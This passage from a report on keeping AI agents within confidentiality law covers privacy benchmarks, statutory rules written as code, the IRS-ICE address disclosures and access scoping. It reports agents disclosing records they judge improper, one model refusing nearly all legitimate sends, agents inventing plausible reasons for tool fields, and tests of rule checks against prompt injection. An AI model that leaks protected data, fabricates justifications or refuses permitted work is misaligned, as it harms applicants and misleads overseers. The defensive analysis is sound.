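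The larger problem is that a model may recognize that a disclosure is improper and make it anyway. PrivacyLens showed a similar gap between judgment and action in 2024. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *MPCI-Bench*, measured the gap with 1,026 pairs of cases, each pair built around one photograph or scanned document that is appropriate to send in only one of the two cases. They asked each model whether sending the image would be appropriate. Separately, they gave it a task that was complete except for the last step and looked at what it sent.

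Qwen3-VL-30B answered about 90% of the questions correctly. Its published scores imply that it rejected about 85% of the improper transfers when asked about them, but as an agent it sent the image in 91.6% of the improper cases. GPT-5 did about as well on the questions and sent the image in 56.9% of those cases. Wang and Zhang interpret these results to mean that models recognise the norm but don't reliably use it to decide whether to act.

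The setup exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the stories make the image useful for the task, which puts the agent under pressure to send it. The question and the action also took place in separate runs, so the norm may never have come up while the agent was working. But a caseworker's request has the same features, so an office learns little about what a model will put in an email by quizzing it on section 6103, even if it answers correctly.

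### Telling the model to be careful

The obvious remedy is to state the rule in the agent's standing instructions. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, tested this on 15 models with 81 medical requests, each of which would breach HIPAA or the GDPR if the model complied. With no warning, models committed the breach 86.46% of the time on average. An instruction to follow all relevant privacy rules, "including HIPAA and GDPR", lowered the rate to 66.75%, though five models still failed in more than 90% of cases. These were chat requests that asked directly for something forbidden, so the results are better evidence of how models obey users than of how they overshare in a routine letter.

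Newer models respond better. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had 599 people mark what agents' messages leaked and what they left out, then used those judgements to guide model judges on 200 test scenarios. The table compares their results with those of two other studies. Because the studies measure usefulness differently, figures should be compared within rows, not down columns.

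| Study and model | Instruction | Cases with a leak | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamber and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Protect privacy | 23.3% to 14.5% | Messages with nothing needed left out: 81.7% to 82.5% |
| Tamber and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | Protect privacy | 34.1% to 22.8% | The same measure: 89.2% to 83.5% |
| Fu and colleagues, GPT-5 | Withhold sensitive information | 27.8% to 21.3% | Needed items delivered: 93.0% to 81.0% |
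| Fu and colleagues, GPT-5 | Reason about the roles and each item first | 27.8% to 22.1% | The same measure: 93.0% to 84.9% |
| Wang and Zhang, Mistral Large 3 | Check privacy norms before sending | 82.1% to 29.6% | Proper images sent: 97.3% to 92.0% |
| Wang and Zhang, Mistral Large 3 | Reason step by step before sending | 82.1% to 8.6% | The same measure: 97.3% to 13.4% |
| Wang and Zhang, Qwen3-VL-8B | Reason step by step before sending | 80.0% to 69.1% | The same measure: 92.5% to 91.0% |

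Every instruction reduced leaks, but most also made the models somewhat less useful. Asking the model to consider the particular flow of information usually reduced usefulness less than a general order to withhold or deliberate. But the same instruction can affect models very differently. Step-by-step reasoning made Mistral refuse nearly everything, including what it should have sent, and hardly affected Qwen. An office therefore can't assume that an instruction from a paper will work on another model.

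Instructions can also increase leakage. In *Loose Lips*, an instruction to share every necessary piece of information but leave out private information raised leakage by 39% on average. A privacy instruction cut leakage by about 61% according to the paper, but its table of six-turn conversations shows a cut of 43% for one model, 16% for another and no reduction for the third.

### Training

Training could make careful behaviour more dependable than a reminder does. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a version for contextual integrity, in which the model reasons about whether each piece of information is appropriate to share in the context before it answers. Training uses a small set of invented scenarios,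 and the scoring rule uses string matching to reward answers that contain the required values and lack the restricted ones. According to *Loyal Agents*, this greatly reduced improper disclosure without hurting task performance.

Tamber and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained three small models with that method and tested them on *PrivacyAlign*. The share of Qwen3-8B's messages that leaked information fell from 74.6% to 42.9%, but the share that left out something needed rose from 41.2% to 54.2%. Only 25.7% of its messages had neither fault, up from 13.3%.

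Tamber and colleagues' own method replaces string matching with a model judge that sees what people said about other replies to the same request. It did better than the older method on all three models. The best of them, a Nemotron model with four billion parameters, produced messages with neither fault 32.6% of the time, compared with 21.9% under the older method and 19.1% before training. The researchers had an interest in this outcome, but they tuned both methods the same way. GPT-5.5 reached 63.2% without this training, so an office's choice of model probably matters more than extra training of a small one, unless the office must run the model on its own computers and can't afford a large one.

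String matching is particularly weak for benefit records because a reply can reveal an amount without stating it. A rule that looks for "$1,840" would give full marks to an agent that sent the housing authority a total of $14,240, even if the authority could work out the $1,840 from that total and the applicant's statement. Training on that rule could teach the agent to disguise figures instead of withholding them. Human reviewers might catch the problem if they knew that the authority already had the statement.

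*Privacy Conductor* (2026) objects more generally that the model still makes the decision, however much it is trained. It also notes that models' judgements about norms change with small variations in the test. A benefits office needs to give the same answer to the same request every time, partly because it may have to defend that answer in court.

### Social norms and statutory rules

So far, a "leak" has mostly meant a disclosure that a reasonable person would find inappropriate, which may differ from what a statute prohibits. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue that researchers who test language models have confused these two standards and misapplied contextual integrity. They examined nine studies, including ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and *GoldCoin*, and all nine replaced social norms with something else, such as statutes, survey answers or a general rule to share as little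 as possible.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu consider law a poor substitute because a legal act can still violate privacy, as photographing a stranger on a train might. They consider survey answers a poor substitute too, because surveys record individual preferences. Patients may dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases, but the rule serves the purposes of medicine. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also point out that none of the nine studies used the part of the theory for judging whether a new information flow is legitimate even though it breaks an existing norm. That judgment requires asking who gains and who loses, which political values the flow affects, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting.

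This criticism has mostly not changed how researchers work. Li and colleagues cite it in *PrivaCI-Bench*, which appeared a month later, but they test legal compliance without answering it. Tamber and colleagues take nearly the opposite position, that human judgement partly defines a privacy violation and so belongs in the scoring. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would presumably call those judgements preferences.

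The critics do allow researchers to use the five-part description to check compliance with a law, provided they don't claim to be measuring privacy in the theory's sense. An office bound by section 6103 can live with that, since compliance is what it needs to measure first. For the office, the criticism matters more in reverse. If statutes aren't norms, then a good score on a test of norms isn't evidence that an agent obeys a statute. The two can come apart in either direction:

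| Disclosure | Would most people accept it? | Does the law allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The office gives the housing authority the IRS interest figure to help decide the applicant's claim for a flat | Probably | No |
| The office sends the same figure to the state's child-support office | Many would | No, although that office can obtain tax data for itself |
| A summary says that a man is probably in treatment, judging by his bus fares | No | Possibly, because the federal treatment rules may not cover a guess |
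| The IRS gives a named person's return to a tax committee of Congress | Many would object | Yes, if the chairman asks in writing |

Tests of norms are especially weak on disclosures that people would accept but the law forbids, because of how researchers build them. To decide what counts as protected, Guo and colleagues had a model play three people, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one relaxed. They asked each person three times and kept an item only if all agreed that the recipient shouldn't have it. The relaxed person objects only to information that is plainly none of the recipient's business, and income is a housing authority's business, so the $1,840 would probably have been dropped before any agent saw the test. AgentCIScope does check the remaining items against the text of a law, but this can't restore an item that has already been dropped.

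The unanimity rule is sensible for research because it gives clear answers, but it removes the cases an office most needs to test, those in which ordinary intuition would allow a disclosure that section 6103 forbids. A model that has absorbed ordinary intuitions will tend to get those cases wrong, however well it scores elsewhere.

How a statute applies also depends on facts that these tests rarely include. The $1,840 is protected if it came from the IRS but not if it came from the applicant, while a test of norms would normally treat both as "income". An exception may require a written request from a named official, which people judging a short scenario would be unlikely to think of. The tests also score only what an agent sends, so they miss cases where it reads information it doesn't need or uses information in a forbidden way inside the office. Fu and colleagues warn against applying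 their results to a particular compliance regime without checking them against the organisation's own policy.

### Unreliable judges and missing officials

Model judges make mistakes, and how often depends on how clear the answer key is. For AgentCIScope, the model judge had an exact list of protected items, and a person who checked 50 tasks agreed with it on 92% of them about whether there had been a leak. Agreement in *CI-Work* was between 83% and 91%. Tamber and colleagues measured how much four strong models agreed with one another when judging without human guidance, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average for leaks was 0.47, and it rose to 0.71 when the judges could see people's comments on other replies to the same request.

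People also disagree about what counts as a leak. Two of Tamber and colleagues' annotators gave the same verdict 78% of the time. The person who checked AgentCIScope's answer key thought that a scholarship committee might properly see a student's detailed marks, which the key had listed as protected. Some of this is real disagreement about norms, which a better judge would not remove. Statutes usually give firmer answers, so judges may do better on statutory tests if they are given the rule and the source of each figure.

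Errors of this size matter little when agents leak in a third of tasks, but they become serious at the much lower rates an office would tolerate. Suppose the benefits office's agent leaks in five of its 5,000 daily outputs, and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The judge would raise about 50 false alarms a day and catch at most five real leaks. If the office estimated its leakage rate from the judge's count, the figure would be about ten times too high. A judge that missed subtle leaks could instead make the figure too low.

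The other obstacle is that these tests rarely include officials. The scenarios in *CI-Work* are corporate, and its most common sensitive items are a company's legal, personnel and financial records. AgentCIScope covers seven laws, including the Privacy Act but not section 6103 or Title 13, and its applications include Salesforce, PayPal and two travel-booking sites. *MPCI-Bench* has government as one of its ten subject areas, but it uses images instead of database records. None of these benchmarks is designed to test whether an agent can tell an IRS figure from the same figure in an applicant's own statement, and request C depends on that distinction.

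## Turning statutory rules into rules software can apply

An office can avoid relying on the model's judgement by having an ordinary program decide whether a request is lawful before the agent gets the record. The program can easily tell an IRS figure from the applicant's own statement if the database stores where each came from. But someone first has to rewrite the statute as conditions that a program can test.

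For each provision, the drafter lists the kinds of record it covers, who may receive them, for what purposes, on what conditions and with what exceptions. Beside each condition, the drafter names the person or system that will supply the fact needed to check it. This is tedious, but it shows early which facts nobody in the office can supply.

The program should refuse a request unless it finds a provision that permits it, and should also refuse when a fact it needs is missing. Section 6103 works the same way, keeping tax information confidential "except as authorized by this title" (as reproduced in Athena Tax's *§6103*). But the program will also refuse anything the drafter forgot to permit, including disclosures the law requires. The drafter therefore has to write down the applicant's right to see her own figures as carefully as the limits on everyone else.

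### Contextual integrity as logic

Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, translated the theory into formal logic. Their model consists of people in roles who send each other messages, and each message contains some type of information about a subject. Some norms permit messages and others restrict them. A message is acceptable if at least one permitting norm covers it and it satisfies every restricting norm. One of their examples is a restriction on psychotherapy notes under HIPAA, which looks like this in slightly simplified form:

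```
inrole(p1, covered-entity) ∧ inrole(p2, individual)
  ∧ (q = p2) ∧ (t ∈ psychotherapy-notes)
→ once ∃p ( inrole(p, psychiatrist) ∧ send(p, p1, approval) )
```

The formula means that if an organisation covered by HIPAA (p1) sends an individual (p2) psychotherapy notes (t) about that same individual (q), a psychiatrist must already have sent the organisation an approval.

The word "once" means "at some time in the past", so a rule that uses it can depend on what has already happened. The benefits office needs such rules because it may not cut a benefit because of a computer match until it has independently verified the income. The program should therefore block a letter announcing a cut unless a caseworker has already recorded the verification.

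The model covers only messages, so it would miss a clerk who looks up a neighbour's tax return or a caseworker who uses interest figures to decide who gets a leaflet.

Later researchers applied similar logic to much more of HIPAA. In *A Formalization of HIPAA for a Medical Messaging System*, Lam, Mitchell and Sundaram (2009) wrote part of the privacy rule as a program that also takes account of a message's purpose and the patient's consent. In *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) formalised all the parts of HIPAA and of GLBA, a US financial privacy law, that govern passing information on. The work exposed ambiguities in both laws. Anyone turning an ambiguous provision into code has to choose one reading, so a lawyer should make that choice and record it.

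*Policy Auditing over Incomplete Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm for checking a rule when the log lacks some of the relevant facts. The algorithm checks as much of the rule as the log allows and outputs the remaining conditions, which someone can check once more information arrives. Garg, Jia and Datta tested it on simulated logs under HIPAA and found it fast enough for practical use. An office could use the same design so that a supervisor reviews only the condition still open instead of the whole request.

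### The benefit-programme exception as a rule

Subsection (l)(7) lets the benefits office use tax data to decide who is eligible and for how much, and subsection (p)(4) restricts access to staff whose duties require it. Together they could become the rule below. A note at the end of each line gives the source of its fact.

```
RULE benefit_exception(item, person, task)

applies if
  item.received_under = "6103(l)(7)"             # database

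permit only if all of these are true
  person.employer = this_office                  # staff directory
  agreement_in_force(item.supplier)              # register of agreements
  task.programme in LISTED_PROGRAMMES            # case system
  person is assigned to task.case                # case system
  item.subject belongs to task.case              # case system
  task.purpose in {eligibility, amount}          # caseworker's selection
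  item.type in NEEDED[programme, purpose]        # table approved by a lawyer

otherwise deny
```

In request A, the caseworker asks whether the applicant qualifies for food assistance. The office received the $1,840 bank interest figure under subsection (l)(7), so the rule applies. The caseworker works for the office, the agreement with the IRS is current, and food assistance is a listed programme. The case is assigned to her, and the figure concerns the applicant. She selected "eligibility" when she opened the task, and the lawyer's table lists bank interest among the facts needed to decide eligibility, so the rule permits the agent to read the figure. The treatment record and the protected address need separate rules.

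In request C, the housing authority asks for the applicant's income, and the program has to consider the applicant's own statement and the $1,840 figure from the IRS. The statement did not arrive under subsection (l)(7), so this rule doesn't cover it, and a separate rule for the food-assistance programme's records would probably permit the office to share it. The IRS figure fails the first condition because the recipient works for the housing authority. The agent can send the statement without the IRS figure.

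A small drafting error would reverse that result. The statute's list of programmes includes some federal housing assistance, so software that checked only whether the recipient helps run a listed programme might well give the housing authority the figure. The clause that names the programme also limits disclosure to the federal housing department, but someone copying the programme into a list could easily omit that limit. A lawyer should therefore write down the correct answers to sample requests, including some that look acceptable but are not, before anyone writes the code.

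A refusal under this rule means only that this exception does not permit the request. Another rule may still permit it.

### What software can verify

The conditions in the rule look alike on the page, but the program can establish some of them much more firmly than others.

| Condition | What software can do | Who supplies the fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The caseworker is assigned to the case | Verify it | The case system |
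| The recipient works for a particular agency | Verify it, if the recipient has logged in or uses a registered address | The staff directory or a list of partner agencies |
| A signed agreement is in force | Verify that it exists and has not expired | The register of agreements |
| The purpose is to decide eligibility | Record what the caseworker declares | The caseworker |
| The caseworker's duties require this item | Apply a decision that someone made in advance, or refer the question | A lawyer or supervisor |
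| A new purpose is compatible with the old one | Refer the question | The office's privacy officer or lawyer |

Even the facts that software can check can be wrong. For example, the case system may still show an assignment that ended last week. Assignment also only approximates the statutory condition, which concerns an employee's duties. A supervisor reviewing a colleague's decision may need a file that isn't assigned to her. The office therefore needs a quick way to record such an assignment, or staff will find a way around the rule.

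A recorded purpose is useful even though no program can tell why a caseworker wants a figure, because the program can compare that purpose with other facts. If a caseworker selects "eligibility" for a claim that closed two years ago, or for 900 people in one day when she has 60 open cases, the program can stop the request and refer it to someone else.

The office can reduce the number of judgement calls by settling the common ones in advance. The rule's NEEDED table records which types of information a decision requires for each programme and purpose, so the office can decide once, with care, instead of hundreds of times in a hurry. The table can't cover every case, however. For example, a table written for eligibility decisions doesn't cover the manager's request for interest income by district.

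### The IRS address disclosures

In 2025 the IRS used an automated check to release tens of thousands of addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and courts later found that the check did not do what the statute required. Section 6103(i)(2) covers disclosures to other federal agencies for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out the conditions for these disclosures. The requesting agency's head or inspector general must ask in writing and give the taxpayer's name and address, the law the agency is investigating under, and the specific reason the information is relevant. The IRS may give the information only to staff who are "personally and directly engaged" in the matter.

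In June 2025 ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS sent it 47,289 addresses. TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026) reports that the IRS's program for checking the requests accepted any entry in ICE's address field that included a five- or nine-digit number, the two lengths of a US postal (ZIP) code. The program therefore accepted entries such as "failed to provide" followed by a made-up ZIP code, as well as addresses with a five-digit house number but no ZIP code.

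If ICE had supplied a taxpayer's identification number, the program next compared the name and number with the IRS's records and released the address on file without comparing it to the address from ICE. *Judge Says IRS 'Violated the IRC Approximately 42,695 Times'* (Bramwell, 2026) quotes Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly's ruling of 26 February 2026. She counted 42,695 such cases among the 47,289 disclosures (90.3%) and held that the IRS had broken the law approximately that many times. The program had compared addresses in only the other 4,594 cases.

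The IRS gave a much lower figure, estimating that less than 5% of the matches were based on incomplete or insufficient addresses. That estimate covered only visibly deficient entries, while the judge counted every disclosure for which the IRS had not confirmed that ICE's address belonged to the taxpayer.

Congress required the address, so a check that accepts a matching name and number instead does not follow the statute, even if they identify a person at least as well. A drafter who replaces a statutory condition with a test that seems just as good is changing the law, and the change can be hard to spot once it is in code.

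The program also withheld addresses that it might have released. TIGTA found that it treated "AVENUE" and "AVE" as different because it required an exact match when ICE gave no identification number.

The condition about staff was also poorly protected. ICE named one employee as personally and directly engaged in more than a million investigations. A check that the field contains a name would accept this entry, but a count of investigations per person would expose the problem.

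Human review had worked earlier, when IRS lawyers and officials turned down two broader requests from ICE, one for about 700,000 people and one for more than 7 million. According to the District Court, when the request for 1.28 million arrived, Treasury officials told IRS staff to bypass the official who had been reviewing it and get approval from another, who gave it the same day. An office that refers questions of judgement to a person should therefore decide in advance who that person is and log any change.

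The written agreement between the agencies repeated the statute's main conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that in February 2026, in a separate case, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the tax code probably permits the disclosures the agreement describes. But in September the same court upheld the order against the procedure the IRS actually used. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, the judges wrote that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the statute and criticised the automated review of millions of records without individual checks. The problem was in the code, so a reviewer who had read only the agreement would have missed it.

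Language model agents make this kind of failure more likely. If a tool requires a reason before it opens a file, a model will usually produce a plausible one, whether or not it is true. The program should therefore take the purpose from the caseworker's selection and the case number from the case system, and ignore whatever the agent writes in those fields.

### Facts that a model supplies

Some facts exist only in ordinary prose. For example, no database field records whether a housing authority's letter explains that the authority needs the applicant's income to decide her application for a flat. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use a model for such facts without letting it make the decision.

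ActGov is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each tool call before it takes effect. It describes the call using a fixed set of facts. It computes some directly, such as whether the current task allows this tool or whether an approval is still outstanding. For others, a model chooses from a short list of values, for example to classify an email address in the call as coming from the user or from an untrusted document. ActGov then combines these facts using simple logic and applies fixed rules to the result.

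The language model GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. A solver, a program that searches for logical counterexamples, looked for any combination of facts under which the rules would permit something a safety requirement forbids. The researchers froze the rules once the solver found none.

The researchers tested ActGov against prompt injection on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. They used half of each benchmark's attacks to build the rules and the other half for testing. The table shows the results for an agent running DeepSeek-v4-pro. "Tasks completed" covers only runs without an attack.

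| Rules in force | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| Rules built on the same benchmark | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| Rules built on the other benchmark | 10.0% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 0.0% |

ActGov stopped nearly every attack on all four models tested when its rules were built for the right setting. The drop in completed tasks ranged from zero for Qwen3.6-flash on AgentDyn to about 17 percentage points for DeepSeek on the same benchmark. Progent, an older system, did slightly better on one combination of model and benchmark, completing 81.6% of AgentDojo tasks with DeepSeek while 0.8% of attacks succeeded. It did much worse on AgentDyn, where agents often have to work out from documents whom to contact.

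The bottom row of the table shows that rules built on one benchmark refused most legitimate work on the other. A benefits office that copied another agency's rules could find its agent refusing legitimate work in the same way.

These tests concern attacks, and none of the rules came from a confidentiality statute. The solver's guarantee also covers only the rules, so the facts that go into them can still be wrong. If the model wrongly records that the $1,840 came from the applicant's statement, a correct rule will release it to the housing authority. The IRS's program failed similarly when it accepted "failed to provide" as an address.

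The office can limit the damage by granting access only on facts from its own systems and using the model's facts only to refuse a request or refer it to a person. In request C, if the model finds no reason for the request in the housing authority's letter, the program would hold back even the applicant's own statement until a caseworker had looked at it. A mistake by the model would cause a delay, but it could not release a protected record.

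### Letting a model decide

Some researchers would let the model itself decide whether to grant access. Zisad (2026), in *LLMAC*, argues that fixed rules are poorly suited to conditions that change as work moves through an organisation, and that administrators struggle to maintain the rules as roles and exceptions multiply. On this view, a trained model could weigh these factors together and explain its decision in plain language.

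The evidence comes from an invented system for handing in and marking homework. It has seven policies, such as one that allows a grade only after at least two reviews. Zisad trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on examples of requests and the correct decisions. The trained model was right 98.5% of the time. Conventional systems were right 58.5% of the time when based on attributes of the user and the record, 27.5% when based on ownership and 14.5% when based on roles.

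This comparison shows that a model can learn written rules fairly well from examples, and that the rival systems did not contain all the rules. The attribute-based system got every grading request wrong, for instance, although checking whether there are two reviews takes one line of code. The comparison does not show that a model is better than rules, because the correct answers came from a program that applied the seven policies, so a set of rules had already decided every case correctly.

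An accuracy of 98.5% would also be too low for the benefits office. If each of its agent's 5,000 daily outputs needed one decision, 75 decisions a day would be wrong. The model's explanations can also be too vague for an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. In one example, the model refused a request because the homework was "already submitted or user not the author", so the user can't tell which reason applied. Zisad leaves prompt injection to future work, although an attacker who used it to influence the model's decision could obtain the record directly.

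The homework test doesn't address a better argument for using a model. Somebody has to decide whether a new purpose is compatible with an old one, and busy supervisors may do it carelessly or inconsistently. A model could at least set out the relevant considerations each time. But there is little evidence that models decide such questions well, and the supervisor might just accept the model's recommendation.

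A model could be more useful for helping to draft the rules. Zisad describes several projects of this kind, including one in which researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a Texas university turn policy documents into structured rules that list who may do what and under which conditions. The results vary with the wording of the prompt and the type of document, so a lawyer would still have to check each rule against the statute, but could do so before the rule affected anyone's records.

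## Limiting what the agent can reach

Even a correct rule doesn't protect records that the agent can read without the rule being applied. Suppose the benefits office gives its agent one database account that can read all 200,000 files, because users might ask about any of them. The case system lets each caseworker open only her own 60 cases. But when she asks the agent about a colleague's case, the agent queries the database through its own account and gets the file. Anyone who can ask the agent a question can use its access this way. Security engineers call such a program a "confused deputy".

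Instructing the agent to check who is asking would leave the access decision to the model. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on the privacy of agents that work with data, reports that even strong models handle conflicting permissions poorly. The survey treats access control as the primary protection because restricting access limits what an agent could expose before anything has leaked.

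### From login to expiry

The alternative is access scoping, which means giving the agent only the records, fields and tools that the current task needs. The caseworker first logs in under her own name. The surrounding program takes her identity from the login, never from the conversation, so the colleague in request B gains no extra access by typing that he is covering the case.

The program then limits the run to one case and one purpose. The caseworker opens the agent from the applicant's page, which supplies the case number, and picks "eligibility" from a menu. She has to do this before the agent reads any documents, because a scanned letter could contain an instruction that names another case.

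With those facts the program issues a credential, a signed digital pass that the database can check. For request A it might look like this:

```
user      caseworker 17
case      48213
purpose   food assistance: eligibility
tools     read_case, search_case_documents, draft_letter
expires   when the task closes, or after 30 minutes
```

The program keeps the credential out of the model's working text, so the model can't alter it or copy it into a letter. Whatever query the agent writes, the database answers from a restricted version of the table:

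```
SELECT own_statement, irs_interest, treatment_participation
FROM   case_files
WHERE  case_id = credential.case
AND    credential.user is assigned to case_id now
```

The WHERE lines filter rows and the SELECT line filters fields. The database checks the assignment at every query, so the agent loses access to the file as soon as a supervisor moves the case to someone else.

The agent's tools need to be limited in the same way. An agent handling an eligibility question needs to read the case, search its documents and draft a letter for the caseworker to send, but it does not need web search or unrestricted email. Each tool also has to use the caseworker's credential. If the document search runs under its own broad account, the agent can use it to reach records the caseworker is not allowed to see.

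When the caseworker closes the task, the credential expires and the program clears the agent's working text. Otherwise this applicant's file would still be in that text when the agent received its next question, about a different applicant.

For requests A and B, the steps cut down what the agent can reach as follows:

| Stage | Request A, from the assigned caseworker | Request B, from the colleague |
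| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own broad account | 200,000 files | 200,000 files |
| Access limited to the user's open cases | 60 files, including the applicant's | 60 files, not including the applicant's |
| Run tied to the applicant's case | 1 file | None |
| Fields limited to the purpose | Her own statement, the $1,840 and, if she consented, confirmation that she attends treatment | None |

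The surname search that opened eleven files would now return one. In both requests, the agent cannot access the protected address or the rest of the treatment record.

Some commercial products already do part of this. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (2025) describes a layer in Salesforce's AI products that retrieves only data the person running the prompt is allowed to see, down to individual fields. This stops users from using the agent to see data they couldn't see themselves. On its own, it would still let the agent read all 60 of a caseworker's files while answering a question about one.

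### Roles, attributes and purposes

There are three common ways to decide what a credential should allow. Role-based access control gives permissions to jobs, attribute-based access control uses facts about the user and the record, and purpose-based access control compares the reason for access with the purpose for which the office collected the data.

| Model | A typical rule in the benefits office | What it gets right | What it misses |
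| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-based | Caseworkers may read case files | Keeps out the technician and the public | Lets every caseworker read all 200,000 files |
| Attribute-based | A caseworker may read a file if the case is open and assigned to her | Refuses the colleague in request B | Lets her use the interest figures for the savings leaflet |
| Purpose-based | Staff may read IRS interest figures only to decide eligibility or benefit amounts | Refuses a query marked "leaflet" | Lets any caseworker in who selects "eligibility", if used alone |

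Role-based control is the industry standard, according to *Consent verification monitoring* (2022), but it can't adjust permissions to what a person is doing. The office needs to check role, assignment and purpose. Need to know depends mostly on the first two and purpose limitation on the third, so a system that checks only one kind of fact can enforce only one of the two statutory rules.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, argue that any yes-or-no check is too coarse for agents. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst ask for a summary of a financial report. The manager gets the figures and client names, and the analyst gets an overview without them. A separate reasoning engine, combining a neural network with formal rules, would evaluate each request and adjust the reply. This is a position paper with no experiments.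 Filtering by field already gives two people different answers to the same question, and it removes restricted fields before the agent can read them. An engine that redacts or paraphrases has to read the whole report first, which is a drawback where inspection alone can be unlawful.

### From Hippocratic databases to masked views

Purpose-based control is older than language models. In 2002 Agrawal, Kiernan, Srikant and Xu proposed "Hippocratic databases", which would store the permitted purposes and the person's consent alongside the data and check each query against them. Byun and Li later formalized the idea with a hierarchy of purposes, so that permission to use data for administering food assistance could cover the narrower purpose of deciding eligibility.

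These designs were hard to use at scale. Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues (*Data Guard*, 2025) say that earlier purpose-based systems could only show or hide whole rows, and that engineers had to rewrite stored data whenever the purposes changed. Data Guard, which they built at LinkedIn, avoids both problems with views. A view is a stored query that acts like a table, and a masked view omits or blanks values its reader is not allowed to see.

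The people who produce a table first label its contents, for example by marking a column as "employer". Each policy then sets a condition for showing labeled data for a particular purpose. For example, a member's employer may be shown for advertising only if the member has agreed. A compiler turns the policies into one masked view for each purpose. When a program queries the original table, a routing layer sends the query to the view for that program's purpose, so the programmer doesn't have to change the query. LinkedIn uses the system to enforce more than 110 policies for over 50 purposes. The system has about 13,000 views on 4,000 tables and covers more than 20,000 table accesses a day.

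Database controls suit agents well because they apply no matter how strange a query the model writes. Lahjouji and Colaco trace these controls from Hippocratic databases to Data Guard and conclude that agents' queries should run inside them. They also found that research on agent security and research on data governance have both neglected the combination of agents and database controls.

A benefits office couldn't copy Data Guard unchanged. LinkedIn attaches the purpose to a service account, the account a program runs under. If the office's agent had one account marked "eligibility", it could read the eligibility data of every applicant, so the office also has to limit access by the caseworker's assignment. The policies Tran and colleagues describe also depend on members' consent, while the office's right to the $1,840 depends on section 6103.

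Masking can mislead an agent too. Data Guard replaces a hidden value with a blank, and a blank interest figure could lead the agent to report that the applicant has no bank interest. The database could return "withheld" instead. For the treatment record, though, that word would reveal that there is something to withhold, so leaving the field out of the view is safer.

Fine-grained filtering slows queries. *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies* (2025) notes that enforcing 1,000 policies can add up to 3,000 conditions to a query. The office can avoid most of this slowdown by writing one rule that checks the table of assignments, instead of a separate rule for each caseworker.

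### Search indexes

Much of a case file consists of scanned letters, which an agent finds through a search index. The indexing program cuts the documents into passages and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The index is a second copy of the documents, and the database's row and field filters don't apply to it unless someone builds them in.

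*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an agent that returns part of a restricted salary file, without any attack on the system, because the search never compared the user's permissions with the file's access list. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in document retrieval, points out that people put sensitive information into documents without realising that a search system will later index them. It recommends controlling access to the embeddings as well as the documents. This is sensible because, as Lahjouji and Colaco note, attackers can reconstruct text from embeddings, so an index of case letters needs the same protection as the letters.

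The simplest way to filter is to search everything and then discard what the user may not see, but this would work badly in the benefits office. If a search returned the ten closest passages from 200,000 files and the program kept only those from the applicant's file, often nothing would be left, and the caseworker would conclude that no letter about the rent exists. The opposite approach is to build a separate index for each set of permissions. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) uses this approach as its benchmark for speed, but the indexes take up a lot of storage when many combinations of roles overlap. The office's problem is easier than most because nearly every letter belongs to exactly one case, so the program can select the case first and search only its few dozen documents.

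The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports a test in which moving the permission check into the database engine cut leaks between customers sharing a system from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. This is weak evidence, since the difference is only two queries. A better reason to trust the method is that the engine never returns a forbidden row, whatever the question. Filters that depend on how a model interprets the question are weaker. One company's confidentiality filter caught only about 74% of what it should have when users left out the project's name.

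All of this depends on accurate labels. The same survey found that some defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of documents were mislabelled. If a clerk scans the clinic's letter into another applicant's file, the filter will deliver it to the wrong caseworker. Labels can also go out of date, for example when a case is reassigned after the nightly indexing. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes systems that check permissions again just before the text reaches the model. This second check catches outdated assignments but not misfiled letters.

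### Permissions on tool calls

Databases and indexes can filter their own contents, but an agent also uses calendars, email and websites. Sharma and Grossman (2026) observe in *AC4A* that an agent usually gets access to either everything in such a service or nothing. Their system arranges a service's contents in a tree. For example, a calendar divides into years, months and days. A permission allows a particular action on one branch of the tree, such as reading the entries for June 2026.

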